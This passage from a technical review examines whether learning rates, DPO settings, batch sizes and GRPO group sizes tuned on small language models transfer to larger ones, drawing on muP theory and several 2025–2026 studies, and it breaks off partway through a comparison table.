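Cue-GRPO wins on pass@256 with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points, but the winner on pass@1 changes with the seed. The paper's main experiment used seed 42, which happens to be the most favourable to Cue-GRPO on both measures. The other two runs do not support the one-point gain in pass@1 seen with that seed.

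Comparisons between separately published models are even less reliable, because each group tests differently. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) lists the test conditions behind a series of small reasoning models. One group allowed 32,768 tokens and sampled at a temperature of 0.6, while another allowed 3,000 tokens and always took the most likely next token. Such choices can change whether training appears to improve a model. In an experiment from *What Broke & Why*, a trained 14B model scored 16.7 points higher than the model it was trained from when both answered directly with their most likely tokens, but 23.6 points lower when both reasoned before answering.

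## Does a learning rate tuned on a small model suit a larger one?

Li, like Tan and colleagues, used one learning rate for every model size, which is fair only if the best rate doesn't change with model size. This also matters in practice, because teams can afford to try ten learning rates on a 1.7B model but not on a 70B one.

Pre-training researchers have a theory of how the best learning rate changes with model size, and it works well within limits. The theory doesn't carry over directly to post-training, which starts from a pre-trained model, so post-training researchers have had to rely on experiments.

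### Why the best rate shifts with width

A model's width, n, is the number of values it passes from one layer to the next. Each output h of a hidden layer is a weighted sum of n inputs:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Most language models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes). AdamW rescales its steps so that their typical size depends on the learning rate η and hardly at all on the size of the gradient. Suppose each weight moves by η, the inputs have a size of about 1, and all n changes push h in the same direction. One step then changes h by about nη, so h changes more in a wider model at the same learning rate.

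| Width | Learning rate | Change in h from one step |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.256 |
| 4,096 | 0.001 | 4.096 |
| 4,096 | 0.0000625 | 0.256 |

In the second row, a single step changes h by about four times its normal size, which would probably destabilise training. Dividing the learning rate by 16, the ratio of the widths, brings the change back to 0.256. Hidden layers therefore need a learning rate proportional to 1/n.

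Maximal update parametrization (muP), which Yang and Hu derived in 2021, applies this reasoning to every part of the network. It sets the initial weights and learning rates so that layer outputs and their changes per step stay the same size as the model gets wider. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) describes how muP differs from the standard approach under AdamW. Its version of the standard approach uses a single learning rate, already scaled as 1/n, for the whole model.

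| Part of the model | Standard | muP |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers: learning rate | 1/n | 1/n |
| Hidden layers: variance of initial weights | 1/n | 1/n |
| Embedding layer: learning rate | 1/n | constant |
| Normalisation layers: learning rate | 1/n | constant |
| Output layer: variance of initial weights | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Attention scores: divisor (d is the size of one attention head) | √d | d |

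The embedding layer turns each token into a list of n numbers by looking up a row in a table. It doesn't sum across the width n, so its learning rate doesn't need to shrink as n grows. In the hidden layers, each output is a sum over n initial weights, which are random and partly cancel. Giving these weights a variance of 1/n therefore keeps the output's variance at about 1 at any width.

With these rules, a team can tune one base rate on a narrow model and calculate the rates for a wide one. Apte (2026) did this for mixture-of-experts models in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, with width 256 as the reference. After 5,000 steps, a base rate of 0.02 was at or near the best for widths of 128, 256 and 512. The rule set the hidden layers' actual rates to 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 at those widths, and it gives 0.005 at width 1,024.

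*Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) reports the same pattern on larger models. It compares a 5.6-billion-parameter proxy with a 20.7-billion-parameter target that is twice as wide. The two models had nearly the same best base learning rate at each amount of training data, up to 100 billion tokens, though that rate fell slightly as the data increased.

### What the width rule leaves out

That downward drift points to a gap in the theory. muP is derived for a fixed number of training steps as width grows, but developers usually train larger models for longer. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) explains that growing both makes the mathematics much more delicate, because the problem the model approaches in the limit changes with the length of the run.

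Apte handles run length with a separate rule from earlier work. If η₀ is the best peak rate for a run of T₀ steps, the best rate for T steps is

η = η₀ × (T / T₀)^(−1/3)

A run eight times as long therefore needs half the learning rate. Apte tested this at width 256 with runs of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps, and the best rates matched after correcting for run length. For a run of about 370,000 steps, the rule lowers 0.02 to 0.0048, which is the peak base rate Apte used for the largest model. That run was about 18 times as long as the longest test run, so its learning rate relied on a large extrapolation.

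Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, got a similar exponent by fitting a formula to experiments. They swept the learning rate on mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters and found that the best rate was proportional to

N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Ten times the data lowers the best rate by 55%, and ten times the parameters lowers it by 40%. A team that corrects only for model size would miss the larger of these effects.

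Zhou and colleagues then compared their formula with muP. They trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each, once with the rate from the formula and once with muP settings transferred from a 2-billion-parameter proxy. At both sizes, the model trained with the formula's rate scored clearly better on tests of general knowledge in English and Chinese. This result is compatible with the successful transfers above, because muP can keep the best base rate the same across model sizes and still produce a worse model than another scheme. The muP runs also relied on extra rules for weight decay and run length, and an error in any of these rules would have made muP look worse.

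Kalra and Barkeshli tested which parts of muP matter by training models from width 128 to 2,048 with all 16 combinations of the four differences in the table. Almost all of muP's advantage came from the embedding layer's learning rate. Giving the standard approach a constant embedding learning rate made it about as good as muP. When the embedding learning rate shrank as 1/n, training became unstable near the best learning rate, and the loss was about three times harder to predict from one width to another.

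Zhou and colleagues, however, found no significant benefit from tuning the embedding layer's learning rate separately. One possible reason is that their fitted rate falls more slowly than 1/n as models get wider, so it slows the embeddings' learning less.

Weight decay complicates transfer further. It pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, by an amount that depends on the learning rate. In Kalra and Barkeshli's runs of fixed length, a little weight decay made the results more predictable across widths but worsened the final loss. When they increased the data in proportion to model size, it no longer worsened the loss. In those runs, a small error in the transferred rate mattered less and less as models got wider without weight decay, but strong weight decay removed most of this benefit. They trained each configuration once, on models of up to about 1 billion parameters, so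 the pattern could differ at the sizes where teams most need to transfer a rate.

### Why a downloaded checkpoint does not fit the theory

muP begins with random weights of a chosen size. RL post-training begins with a checkpoint, whose weights already contain what the model learned in pre-training. Replacing them with new random weights would erase that learning.

Developers also can't make a narrower copy of a checkpoint to tune on. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, give this as the reason muP's usual procedure is unavailable in post-training. The nearest substitute is a smaller model from the same family, but that model was pre-trained separately, possibly on different data or for a different length of time, and it will solve different problems. A team could still reduce the learning rate in proportion to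 1/n when moving to the larger model, but that would be a guess, because the rule's derivation assumes random starting weights.

### DPO settings from 0.6B to 14B

The most detailed test of transfer between checkpoints uses DPO. Mahadik and colleagues first trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to follow instructions. They then trained each model with DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs, for about 2,000 steps with a batch size of 128. They varied the learning rate and β, which controls how strongly DPO keeps the model close to its starting point.

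All five model sizes shared the same nine settings, which paired each learning rate (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) with each β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). Mahadik and colleagues scored every model on eleven benchmarks. Four used another language model to judge the quality of chat responses, and the other seven were fixed tests of subjects such as science, mathematics and common sense. The table shows how similarly the nine settings ranked at different model sizes, measured by rank correlation.

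| Sizes compared | Chat benchmarks | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B with 1.7B | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 4B, 8B and 14B with one another | 0.48 to 0.82 | −0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.6B or 1.7B with 4B, 8B or 14B | −0.72 to −0.13 | −0.78 to −0.25 |

The same settings tended to work well on the two smallest models, and on chat the same was true of the three largest, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. Settings that worked well on a small model therefore tended to work badly on a large one. The setting that Mahadik and colleagues would have chosen at 1.7B was the worst of the nine at 4B over all benchmarks, a transfer regret of 1.00. At 4B, DPO improved the model by 176 Elo points over its starting checkpoint, but the worst settings in the full grid left it below that checkpoint.

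A shift in the best learning rate could cause a reversal like this even if small and large models behave in fundamentally similar ways. Suppose that performance falls steadily as the learning rate moves away from its best value, and that this value is 4 × 10⁻⁶ for a small model and 0.4 × 10⁻⁶ for a large one. From best to worst, the three rates in the grid then rank 4, 2, 1 for the small model and 1, 2, 4 for the large one. The shift reverses the ranking completely because the grid covers only a fourfold range.

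Some of the results fit this explanation. Mahadik and colleagues also tried lower rates at 4B, and the best one for chat was 0.4 × 10⁻⁶, below every rate in the shared grid. Their estimates of the best rate for chat generally fall as the models get larger, although they rise between 0.6B and 1.7B. They present the trend as a description of five models and warn against using it to predict the best rate for another size. That warning seems right, because a team that extrapolated from the two smallest models would have raised the learning rate when it needed to lower it.

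The best learning rate also depended on the benchmark. At 4B, it was 2 × 10⁻⁶ on the fixed tests, five times the best rate for chat. Chat results were unreliable at 0.6B, where two different judge models' rankings of the nine settings had a correlation of −0.27, perhaps because the responses were too similar to tell apart. From 1.7B upwards, the correlations were 0.90 to 0.98. A team that tuned for chat quality on the 0.6B model could have chosen a setting that mostly reflected its choice of judge.

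### Changing the dataset, and the trouble with validation loss

The settings that Mahadik and colleagues chose on one preference dataset suited a second, UltraFeedback, less well as the models got larger. At 1.7B, the best settings for the two datasets differed only in β, but from 4B upwards they also differed in learning rate.

Run length, as well as differences in content, may have contributed to the change. UltraFeedback has 60,000 training pairs, so one pass took about 469 steps, compared with 2,031 for the other dataset. If the cube-root rule from pre-training applied to DPO, the shorter run would need a learning rate about 1.6 times as high. The larger models did do best at higher rates on UltraFeedback, where the best rate was the highest one tested. Training on both datasets for the same number of steps would show how much of the change came from run length.

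Validation loss was a poor guide to the best setting for DPO. The muP experiments used it to find the best learning rate, which suits pre-training because the loss directly measures the task of predicting text. In DPO, it measures how well the model separates the better answer from the worse one in held-out pairs, and the result depends partly on β. Across all sizes, the correlation between low validation loss and good benchmark scores was 0.10 to 0.18. At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest loss had the worst chat scores. The correlation was also unreliable among runs with the same β, ranging from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on the model. A learning rate could therefore transfer perfectly by validation loss and still be a bad choice for the finished model.

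### Short trials on the target model

Mahadik and colleagues found that early training of the target model itself was a more dependable guide. They ranked the settings by benchmark score after 600 steps, about 30% of the run, and compared this ranking with the final one.

| Model | Rank correlation between step 600 and the end |
|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.85 |
| 8B | 0.76 |
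| 14B | 0.63 |

At 4B, the setting that led at step 600 was also the best at the end, so choosing it then gave a regret of zero, compared with 1.00 for transfer from 1.7B. On UltraFeedback, the correlations for chat were 0.65 to 0.85 after a similar share of training.

This approach takes more compute than tuning on a small model, but much less than a full search. Running nine settings for 30% of the planned length takes the compute of 2.7 full runs, and finishing the best one adds another 0.7. The total is 3.4 full runs, compared with nine for a full search, not counting evaluation. The correlation was lowest at 14B, where a mistake wastes the most compute, so continuing the top two or three settings would be safer than continuing only the top one.

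Each trial also has to be the beginning of a full run, with the full run's learning rate schedule. Mahadik and colleagues used a learning rate that fell to zero over the whole run, and at step 600 it was still nearly 80% of its peak. In separate 600-step runs, the rate would have reached zero by then, and the settings might have ranked differently.

Search software can make some of these choices automatically, using results from finished or partial trials to pick the next setting. In simulations based on the recorded runs, several such methods beat random search when given enough compute for about sixteen full runs. With enough for only about two, none did detectably better than random search, because most of the budget was used up before there were any results to guide the search.

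The study has limits besides its single training seed. The best β on the first dataset was always 0.01, the lowest value in the shared grid, so an even lower one might have been better. The five-size comparison covers only one model family. DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, while in online RL a learning rate that is too high changes the answers the model will train on next. Some of Khatri and colleagues' recipes became unstable only after thousands of GPU-hours, and an early trial would not have revealed a learning rate that causes instability that late.

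### Learning rates for GRPO

Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence on this question for GRPO in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*. They studied whether post-training should use the same optimiser as pre-training, and tuned the learning rate for each optimiser to make the comparison fair. They used AdamW and Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix about equally strongly in all directions.

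The researchers trained four models on 35,000 maths problems for 272 steps. Each update used 256 problems, with four rollouts per problem. Two of the models were their own and shared the same 1.2-billion-parameter design. One had been trained with AdamW throughout its earlier training, and the other with Muon. For each model, they chose the learning rate that gave the highest final accuracy on 4,500 held-out problems.

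| Starting model | Best rate with AdamW | Best rate with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2B, earlier training with AdamW | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2B, earlier training with Muon | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

With AdamW, the best learning rate for the 1.7B model was also the best for the 4B model. With Muon, the best rate for the 4B model was only one step lower in the sweep. That difference could be noise, because Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues repeated only the best rates with extra seeds. For these two models, tuning the learning rate for GRPO on the smaller one would have worked well.

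This is a much better result than DPO gave for the same two sizes of Qwen3. It also differs from SFT in the same paper, where the best rate fell from 4 × 10⁻⁵ at 1.7B to 2 × 10⁻⁵ at 4B and 8B, and 1 × 10⁻⁵ at 14B. GRPO may be less sensitive to model size, but a single comparison over a 2.4-fold increase in parameters cannot establish that, and it gives only weak support to Tan and colleagues' decision to use one rate from 0.5B to 72B. The runs were also short, so they do not show whether longer GRPO runs need lower rates, as longer pre-training runs do.

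Parameter count alone is not a reliable guide to the best learning rate. The two 1.2B models have the same design, but their best GRPO rates differed by a factor of two with AdamW and four with Muon. Earlier training made more difference here than the step from 1.7B to 4B did. Two downloaded models of equal size could also need different rates if their developers trained them differently.

The right learning rate also depends on the optimiser. Muon needed two to four times AdamW's rate in GRPO, although it had needed the same rate or a lower one in SFT. At the same nominal rate, AdamW's steps were larger than Muon's, but at most by a factor of about 1.4, which explains only part of the gap. AdamW also moved the model further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, so a team changing optimiser may learn more by comparing this drift than by comparing learning rates. When Zhao,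 Wertheimer and colleagues tuned both optimisers, the two gave similar results. Qwen3-1.7B scored 77.8% on MATH-500 with AdamW and 78.2% with Muon.

### Tuning on part of the target model

Chen and colleagues propose another way to avoid tuning on a separate small model. A language model is a stack of blocks (Llama-3.1-8B has 32). Their method, TipSweep, trains only the last block at several learning rates, keeps the rest of the model frozen, and uses a formula to convert the best rate into one for the whole stack. Because the last block is part of the full model, it has the same width and pre-training.

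When k blocks are training, the best learning rate is proportional to 1/k if the weights are stored in 32 bits and to 1/√k if they are stored in 16. The proposed explanation for the 1/k rule is that each block was observed to contribute about equally to the fall in the loss. For small steps, the total fall is then proportional to k times the learning rate, so keeping it constant as k grows requires a learning rate proportional to 1/k.

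With 16-bit weights, rounding removes many of the changes. In the common bfloat16 format, the numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.000001 to a weight of 0.02 leaves it unchanged. Near 0.0001 the numbers are much closer together, and the same change is kept. A higher learning rate therefore makes each change larger and also lets more weights change. The fall in the loss becomes proportional to k × η², which gives a best rate proportional to 1/√k. Chen and colleagues confirmed that rounding was responsible by rounding up or down at random, which preserves small changes on average. The best rate then followed the 1/k rule again.

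The difference is large in practice. The table shows their results for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a 32-block model that they fine-tuned on programming examples.

| | 32-bit weights | 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Best rate for the last block | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Calculated rate for all 32 blocks | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark | 64.0% | 64.0% |

The two full-model learning rates differ by a factor of eight, although the model, data and final score are the same. Copying a published learning rate without checking the number format could cause a larger error than any plausible effect of model size.

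Chen and colleagues tested the rule for GRPO by training Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems for 100 steps, with different numbers of blocks (k). In theory, the best learning rate is proportional to k^−1 for 32-bit weights and k^−0.5 for 16-bit weights. The fitted exponents were −0.80 and −0.57. For a 32-fold increase in the number of blocks, the theoretical exponents would give a learning rate half as high as the fit suggests with 32-bit weights, and about 1.3 times as high with 16-bit weights. The 32-bit error may do little harm, because performance changed only slowly around the best rate, but the test covers one model and a very short run.

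The best learning rate scales differently for LoRA. In SFT experiments on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the best rate for 32-bit LoRA weights was roughly proportional to 1/√k rather than 1/k. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because LoRA changes each weight matrix by adding the product of two smaller matrices. They did not test LoRA with RL, so a team that trains LoRA weights with GRPO can't take a rule from their results.

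The method saves less computation in RL than in fine-tuning on fixed data. With fixed data, the software can run the frozen blocks once, store their outputs and reuse them for every learning rate. For a sweep of 16 rates on Llama-2-7B, this cuts the computation by a factor of about eight. In RL, each trial generates its own rollouts, so stored outputs can't be reused, and the method cuts the training computation by less than a factor of three per trial. Each trial still needs the full model to generate its rollouts.

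## What changes when the number of rollouts or the batch size changes?

Small and large runs usually differ in how many rollouts go into each update. A team with a few GPUs might sample 8 answers per problem and train on 256 at a time, while a large laboratory can sample 64 per problem and train on several thousand at a time. Changing the batch size changes the best learning rate, so a rate that worked in the small run can be wrong for the large one even if the model is the same.

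Published results on group size disagree, in large part because the studies held different things fixed. One study favours groups of 512, another favours 32, and a third finds no difference between 8 and 32.

### The sampling budget

Cheng and colleagues measure the compute of a run by its sampling budget C, the total number of rollouts that the model generates:

C = problems per update × group size (n) × number of updates

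With a fixed rollout budget, a larger group means fewer problems per update or fewer updates. The table shows the effect for a budget of 1,048,576 rollouts, with 32 problems per update and a training set of 6,000 problems.

| Group size n | Batch size | Updates | Passes through the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 4,096 | 21.8 |
| 64 | 2,048 | 512 | 2.7 |
| 512 | 16,384 | 64 | 0.3 |

With groups of 8 rollouts, the model trains on each problem about 22 times and updates its weights 4,096 times. With groups of 512, it updates only 64 times and never trains on two-thirds of the problems. The comparison therefore changes the batch size, the number of updates and the amount of repetition along with the group size.

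### The best group size grows with the budget

For *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of maths problems. Before training, the model solved the 6,000 easy problems 30 to 60% of the time and the 5,000 hard ones at most 6.25% of the time. The two sets needed different regularisation to keep training stable. The researchers varied the group size from 8 to 2,048 and the number of problems per update from 32 to 1,024, with a cap on the batch size. For each group size, they fitted a sigmoid to the validation score as the number of rollouts grew, then checked which group size had the highest curve at each budget.

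With 32 problems per update, the best group size rose with the budget and then levelled off. On the easy problems it levelled off at about 512, and groups of up to 2,048 did no better. On the hard problems it levelled off lower, and groups of 512 ended with a worse score. Runs with small groups improved fastest at first but flattened sooner, so a group size chosen from a short trial would tend to be too small for a long run. The same trend appeared when Cheng and colleagues counted tokens instead of rollouts, and when they replaced GRPO with PPO or CISPO.

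Smaller groups of rollouts work better on hard problems, even though more attempts give the model more chances to succeed. Cheng and colleagues argue that with very large groups, most rollouts go to problems the model still cannot solve. Smaller groups leave room for more updates on the problems it sometimes solves.

On the easy set, changing the group size moved the validation score by 9.2%, while changing the number of problems per update moved it by 1.9%. On the hard set, the figures were 3.1% for group size and 2.2% for problems per update. The validation sets had 300 problems with four answers each, which gives a sampling error of roughly one point, so neighbouring group sizes are hard to tell apart on the hard set.

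The trend carried over to the other two models, but the best group size did not. On their easy problems, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B stopped improving or got worse at a group size of 128. Reducing the training set to 500 problems lowered the best group size for the 7B model from 512 to 256, because groups of 512 led to overfitting. A team can therefore expect to need larger groups in a longer run, but 512 may not be the best size for its model and dataset.

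With 1,024 problems per update, the best group size levelled off at only 16. The maximum batch on the hard set was 16,384 rollouts, so no larger group was possible at that setting. Cheng and colleagues note that this limit may explain the result, but they leave the question open.

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a different rule, in which the best group size depends on the model and the data but not on the budget. Its experiments only partly support this rule. With a fixed budget of 1,024 rollouts per problem, groups of 32 were best on GSM8K at almost every stage of training. On MATH, a harder set, the best size was mostly 64 but rose to 128 as the budget grew, as Cheng and colleagues' results would suggest.

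The effect of group size also depends on how success is measured. Cheng and colleagues found that larger groups mainly helped the model get all four attempts right on easy problems and at least one of four right on hard problems. On problems the model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, a model trained with groups of 256 solved more problems at least once than one trained with groups of 64, but it was less reliable.

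### Why would a larger group help?

Larger groups are more likely to find rare correct answers in a single update, but they don't find more over a whole run with a fixed budget, which weakens this as a possible explanation for the effect of group size. Suppose every problem has a pass rate of 0.1% and the model doesn't change during training. Each run in the budget table would then produce about 1,050 correct answers, whatever its group size. Only mixed groups give a learning signal, and there would be about 1,045 of them with groups of 8, 1,016 with groups of 64 and 821 with groups of 512.

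If there is only one training problem, theory even favours small groups. Cheng and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that the remaining error after t updates is at most on the order of

a / (nt) + b / t

where a and b are constants. With a fixed number of rollouts, nt is constant, so the first term doesn't depend on the group size. The second equals bn / (nt), which grows with n. The best choice would be the smallest group and the most updates.

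Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference between this theory and their experiments to interference between problems, where an update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another. They compared the final pass rates on each training problem for groups of 8 and 128 at equal compute. With groups of 8, the easy problems split into a cluster that the model nearly always solved and one that it hardly ever solved, although it had started with a pass rate of at least 30% on all of them. With groups of 128, the gains were more even. In the budget table, a run with groups of 8 makes about 190 updates on other problems before it returns to a given one, and any of those updates could lower its pass rate on that problem.

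Training on a single problem removes this kind of interference. In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters this way. With one rollout per update, a Llama model learned within about 200 updates to solve its training problem every time, and its pass rate on the MATH test set rose from about 2% to 40%. More rollouts per update made learning faster but improved the test score only when the problem was very hard. This fits the interference explanation, though the experiment did not test it directly.

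Larger groups also give a more precise estimate of the mean reward, which could make the advantages more accurate. Cheng and colleagues tested this by generating 256 rollouts per problem, using all of them to calculate the advantages, and then training on a random 64. This worked about as well as ordinary groups of 64 and worse than training on all 256, so more precise advantages were not the main benefit of larger groups. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the main benefit was broader exploration. However, training on all 256 also made the batch four times as large, so the experiment does not separate the effect of exploration from that of batch size.

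### The learning rate has to grow with the batch

Cheng and colleagues raised the learning rate η in proportion to the square root of the batch size B:

η = η₀ × √(B / B₀)

Here η₀ is a learning rate that works well at batch size B₀. If the batch size is multiplied by four, the learning rate doubles. Malladi and colleagues derived this rule for Adam-type optimisers in 2022.

Each rollout gives a noisy estimate of the direction in which the weights should move. Let s be the size of the useful part and σ the size of the noise. Averaging over B rollouts leaves s unchanged and reduces the noise to σ / √B. AdamW divides each step by the typical size of the gradient, which is about σ / √B when noise dominates. The useful part of a step is therefore ηs√B / σ. A total of N rollouts pays for N / B updates, so the total progress is

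(N / B) × ηs√B / σ = ηNs / (σ√B)

If the learning rate η grows as the square root of the batch size B, N rollouts produce the same progress at any batch size. If η stays fixed, the number of rollouts needed for the same progress grows as √B, so a batch 16 times as large needs four times as many rollouts.

Cheng and colleagues tested the square-root rule by increasing the batch from 1,024 to 8,192 rollouts. Keeping the learning rate at 10⁻⁶ made learning slow, and multiplying it by eight made training unstable. Multiplying it by √8 (about 2.8) worked best. Pre-training seems to need a similar adjustment. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that the best learning rate grew in proportion to the batch size raised to the power 0.56, close to the square-root rule's 0.5.

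### How far the rule held on a 30B model

In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent tested the rule on a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. The team trained it with GRPO on 4,853 maths problems, using groups of 8 rollouts, and varied the number of problems per update from 64 to 4,096. The table shows what each run needed to reach a score of about 77% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

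| Problems per update | Batch size | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁶) | Updates | Rollouts trained on | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 0.71 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1.00 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 1.41 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 4,096 | 2.00 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 2.83 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 4.00 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 5.66 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |
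| 256, learning rate not adjusted | 2,048 | 1.00 | 100 | 204,800 | 16.9 |

Li and colleagues plotted learning curves against the number of rollouts and found that they nearly matched for batch sizes from 64 to 1,024 problems per update. The curves no longer matched at 2,048 problems, where the model needed 1.6 times as many rollouts as at 128.

In the last row, the batch doubled from 128 to 256 problems while the learning rate stayed at 10⁻⁶, and the model needed 67% more rollouts. The true increase could be as low as 50%, because Li and colleagues tested the model only at intervals during training. The simplified argument above implies an increase of 41%. A researcher who made this comparison without adjusting the learning rate would conclude that larger batches waste data.

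Larger batches also saved time on the same hardware. Generating many answers at once uses a GPU more efficiently, because each generation step loads the model's weights from memory regardless of how many answers are being generated. A run with 1,024 problems per update took 29% less time than one with 128, although both trained on the same number of rollouts.

Li and colleagues also tested whether batch size should count problems or rollouts. They compared groups of 8 rollouts with groups of 16 on half as many problems, which kept the total number of rollouts the same. The learning curves were similar, so learning depended on the total number of rollouts, at least for those two group sizes.

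### The critical batch size

The breakdown at 2,048 problems resembles a limit from supervised learning called the critical batch size. In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues modelled the number of updates K needed to reach a target as

K = Kmin × (1 + Bcrit / B)

Kmin is the number of updates needed with an extremely large batch, and Bcrit is the critical batch size. Suppose Kmin is 10 and Bcrit is 10,000. A batch of 1,000 needs 110 updates and 110,000 examples, while a batch of 10,000 needs 20 updates and 200,000 examples. A batch of 100,000 needs 11 updates and 1.1 million examples. The last tenfold increase therefore saves only nine updates and uses more than five times as much data.

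The limit exists because averaging helps only while noise dominates the gradient. During that phase, doubling the batch should multiply the size of the gradient by about 1/√2, or 0.71. Li and colleagues saw almost exactly this trend up to 1,024 problems per update, but the last doubling, from 2,048 to 4,096, shrank the gradient less, multiplying its size by 0.82. A team could measure how the gradient shrinks on its own target model without completing a run at every batch size.

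But the breakdown may not be a true critical batch size. Li and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate, and acknowledge that adjusting other settings might have extended the range. The results also fit McCandlish and colleagues' formula poorly, since it predicts that the run with 4,096 problems should need more rollouts than the one with 2,048. The measurement is coarse because those runs had only 6 and 12 updates.

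Li and colleagues found a lower limit when they repeated the experiment with PPO on one of Tencent's own mixture-of-experts models, using one rollout per problem. The curves matched for batches of 256 to 2,048 rollouts but not 4,096, whereas with GRPO they had still matched at 8,192. The square-root rule worked in both settings, but the maximum batch size did not carry over from one to the other. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that even in pre-training, the theory's original relation no longer holds with the learning-rate schedules that developers now use.

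### Small batches lead early

Khatri and colleagues found a larger difference between batch sizes. They trained their 8B model with batches of 512, 768 and 2,048 rollouts and fitted the ScaleRL sigmoid to each run.

| Batch size | Ceiling A | B | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| 768 | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |

The largest batch has the highest ceiling but takes about four times as long to reach its midpoint. If the model starts at a pass rate of 30%, these values put the batch of 2,048 more than 6 points behind the batch of 512 at 16,000 GPU-hours, and ahead only after about 34,000. Even Khatri and colleagues' 16,000-hour comparisons would have been too short to show which of these two batch sizes is better in the long run.

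The larger batch also avoided the early stall on outside benchmarks seen with smaller batches, and answers cut off at the length limit disrupted training less. At a batch size of 2,048, the share of these answers sometimes approached 7%, but training stayed stable, probably because each batch still had enough complete answers.

These runs are also evidence against Cui and colleagues' proposal to predict scores from entropy. The runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 had almost the same entropy at each step, yet the larger batch scored much better on outside benchmarks.

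These results appear to conflict with Li and colleagues' matching curves, which cover the same range of batch sizes. The learning rate may explain part of the difference. If it does not rise with the batch size, a model trained on larger batches learns more slowly from each rollout, which would produce the early lag. Run length is another likely reason. Li and colleagues followed their runs for fewer than 300,000 rollouts, while Khatri and colleagues' longest run used about 15 million. Two batch sizes could give matching results over the first 2% of such a run and different results later. Li and colleagues' result therefore supports exchanging one batch size for another in a short run, but it is weak evidence about the performance ceiling.

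### Why studies of group size disagree

When Khatri and colleagues varied the group size, they kept the batch at 768 rollouts and changed the number of problems to compensate.

| Group size | Problems per update | Ceiling A | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96 | 0.585 | 2,542 |
| 16 | 48 | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 24 | 32 | 0.590 | 3,054 |
| 32 | 24 | 0.595 | 2,936 |

The ceilings differ by at most 0.025, only slightly more than the paper's margin of error of 0.02, and they show no trend. Khatri and colleagues conclude that group size is a secondary choice at this batch size, but they leave open whether it matters for batches above about 2,000. Cheng and colleagues studied fixed batches of 4,096 to 16,384 rollouts. On easy problems, many problems with small groups worked best in short runs, while fewer problems with larger groups worked best in long runs. On hard problems, the pattern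 was irregular.

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to play the video game Snake, shown as a grid of text characters, and found a clear advantage for small groups in most conditions. Every run had 6,144 rollouts and each update used a single group, so a run with groups of 32 made 192 updates and one with groups of 512 made only 12.

Tan and colleagues tested groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 rollouts per problem on 7B models. When the number of training problems was equal, groups of 32 always did best, which is unsurprising because they used eight times as many rollouts as groups of 4. When compute was equal, small groups did better with small budgets and large groups with large ones, which agrees with Cheng and colleagues' results.

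A fourth approach is to fix the number of updates. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports runs of 8,000 updates on a 1.7B model, with 32 problems per update. Raising the group size from 4 to 16 rollouts per problem increased pass@1 from 46.5% to 46.9% and pass@32 from 73.2% to 75.1%, which are small gains for four times as many rollouts.

| Study | Held fixed | Changed with the group size | Result |
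|---|---|---|---|
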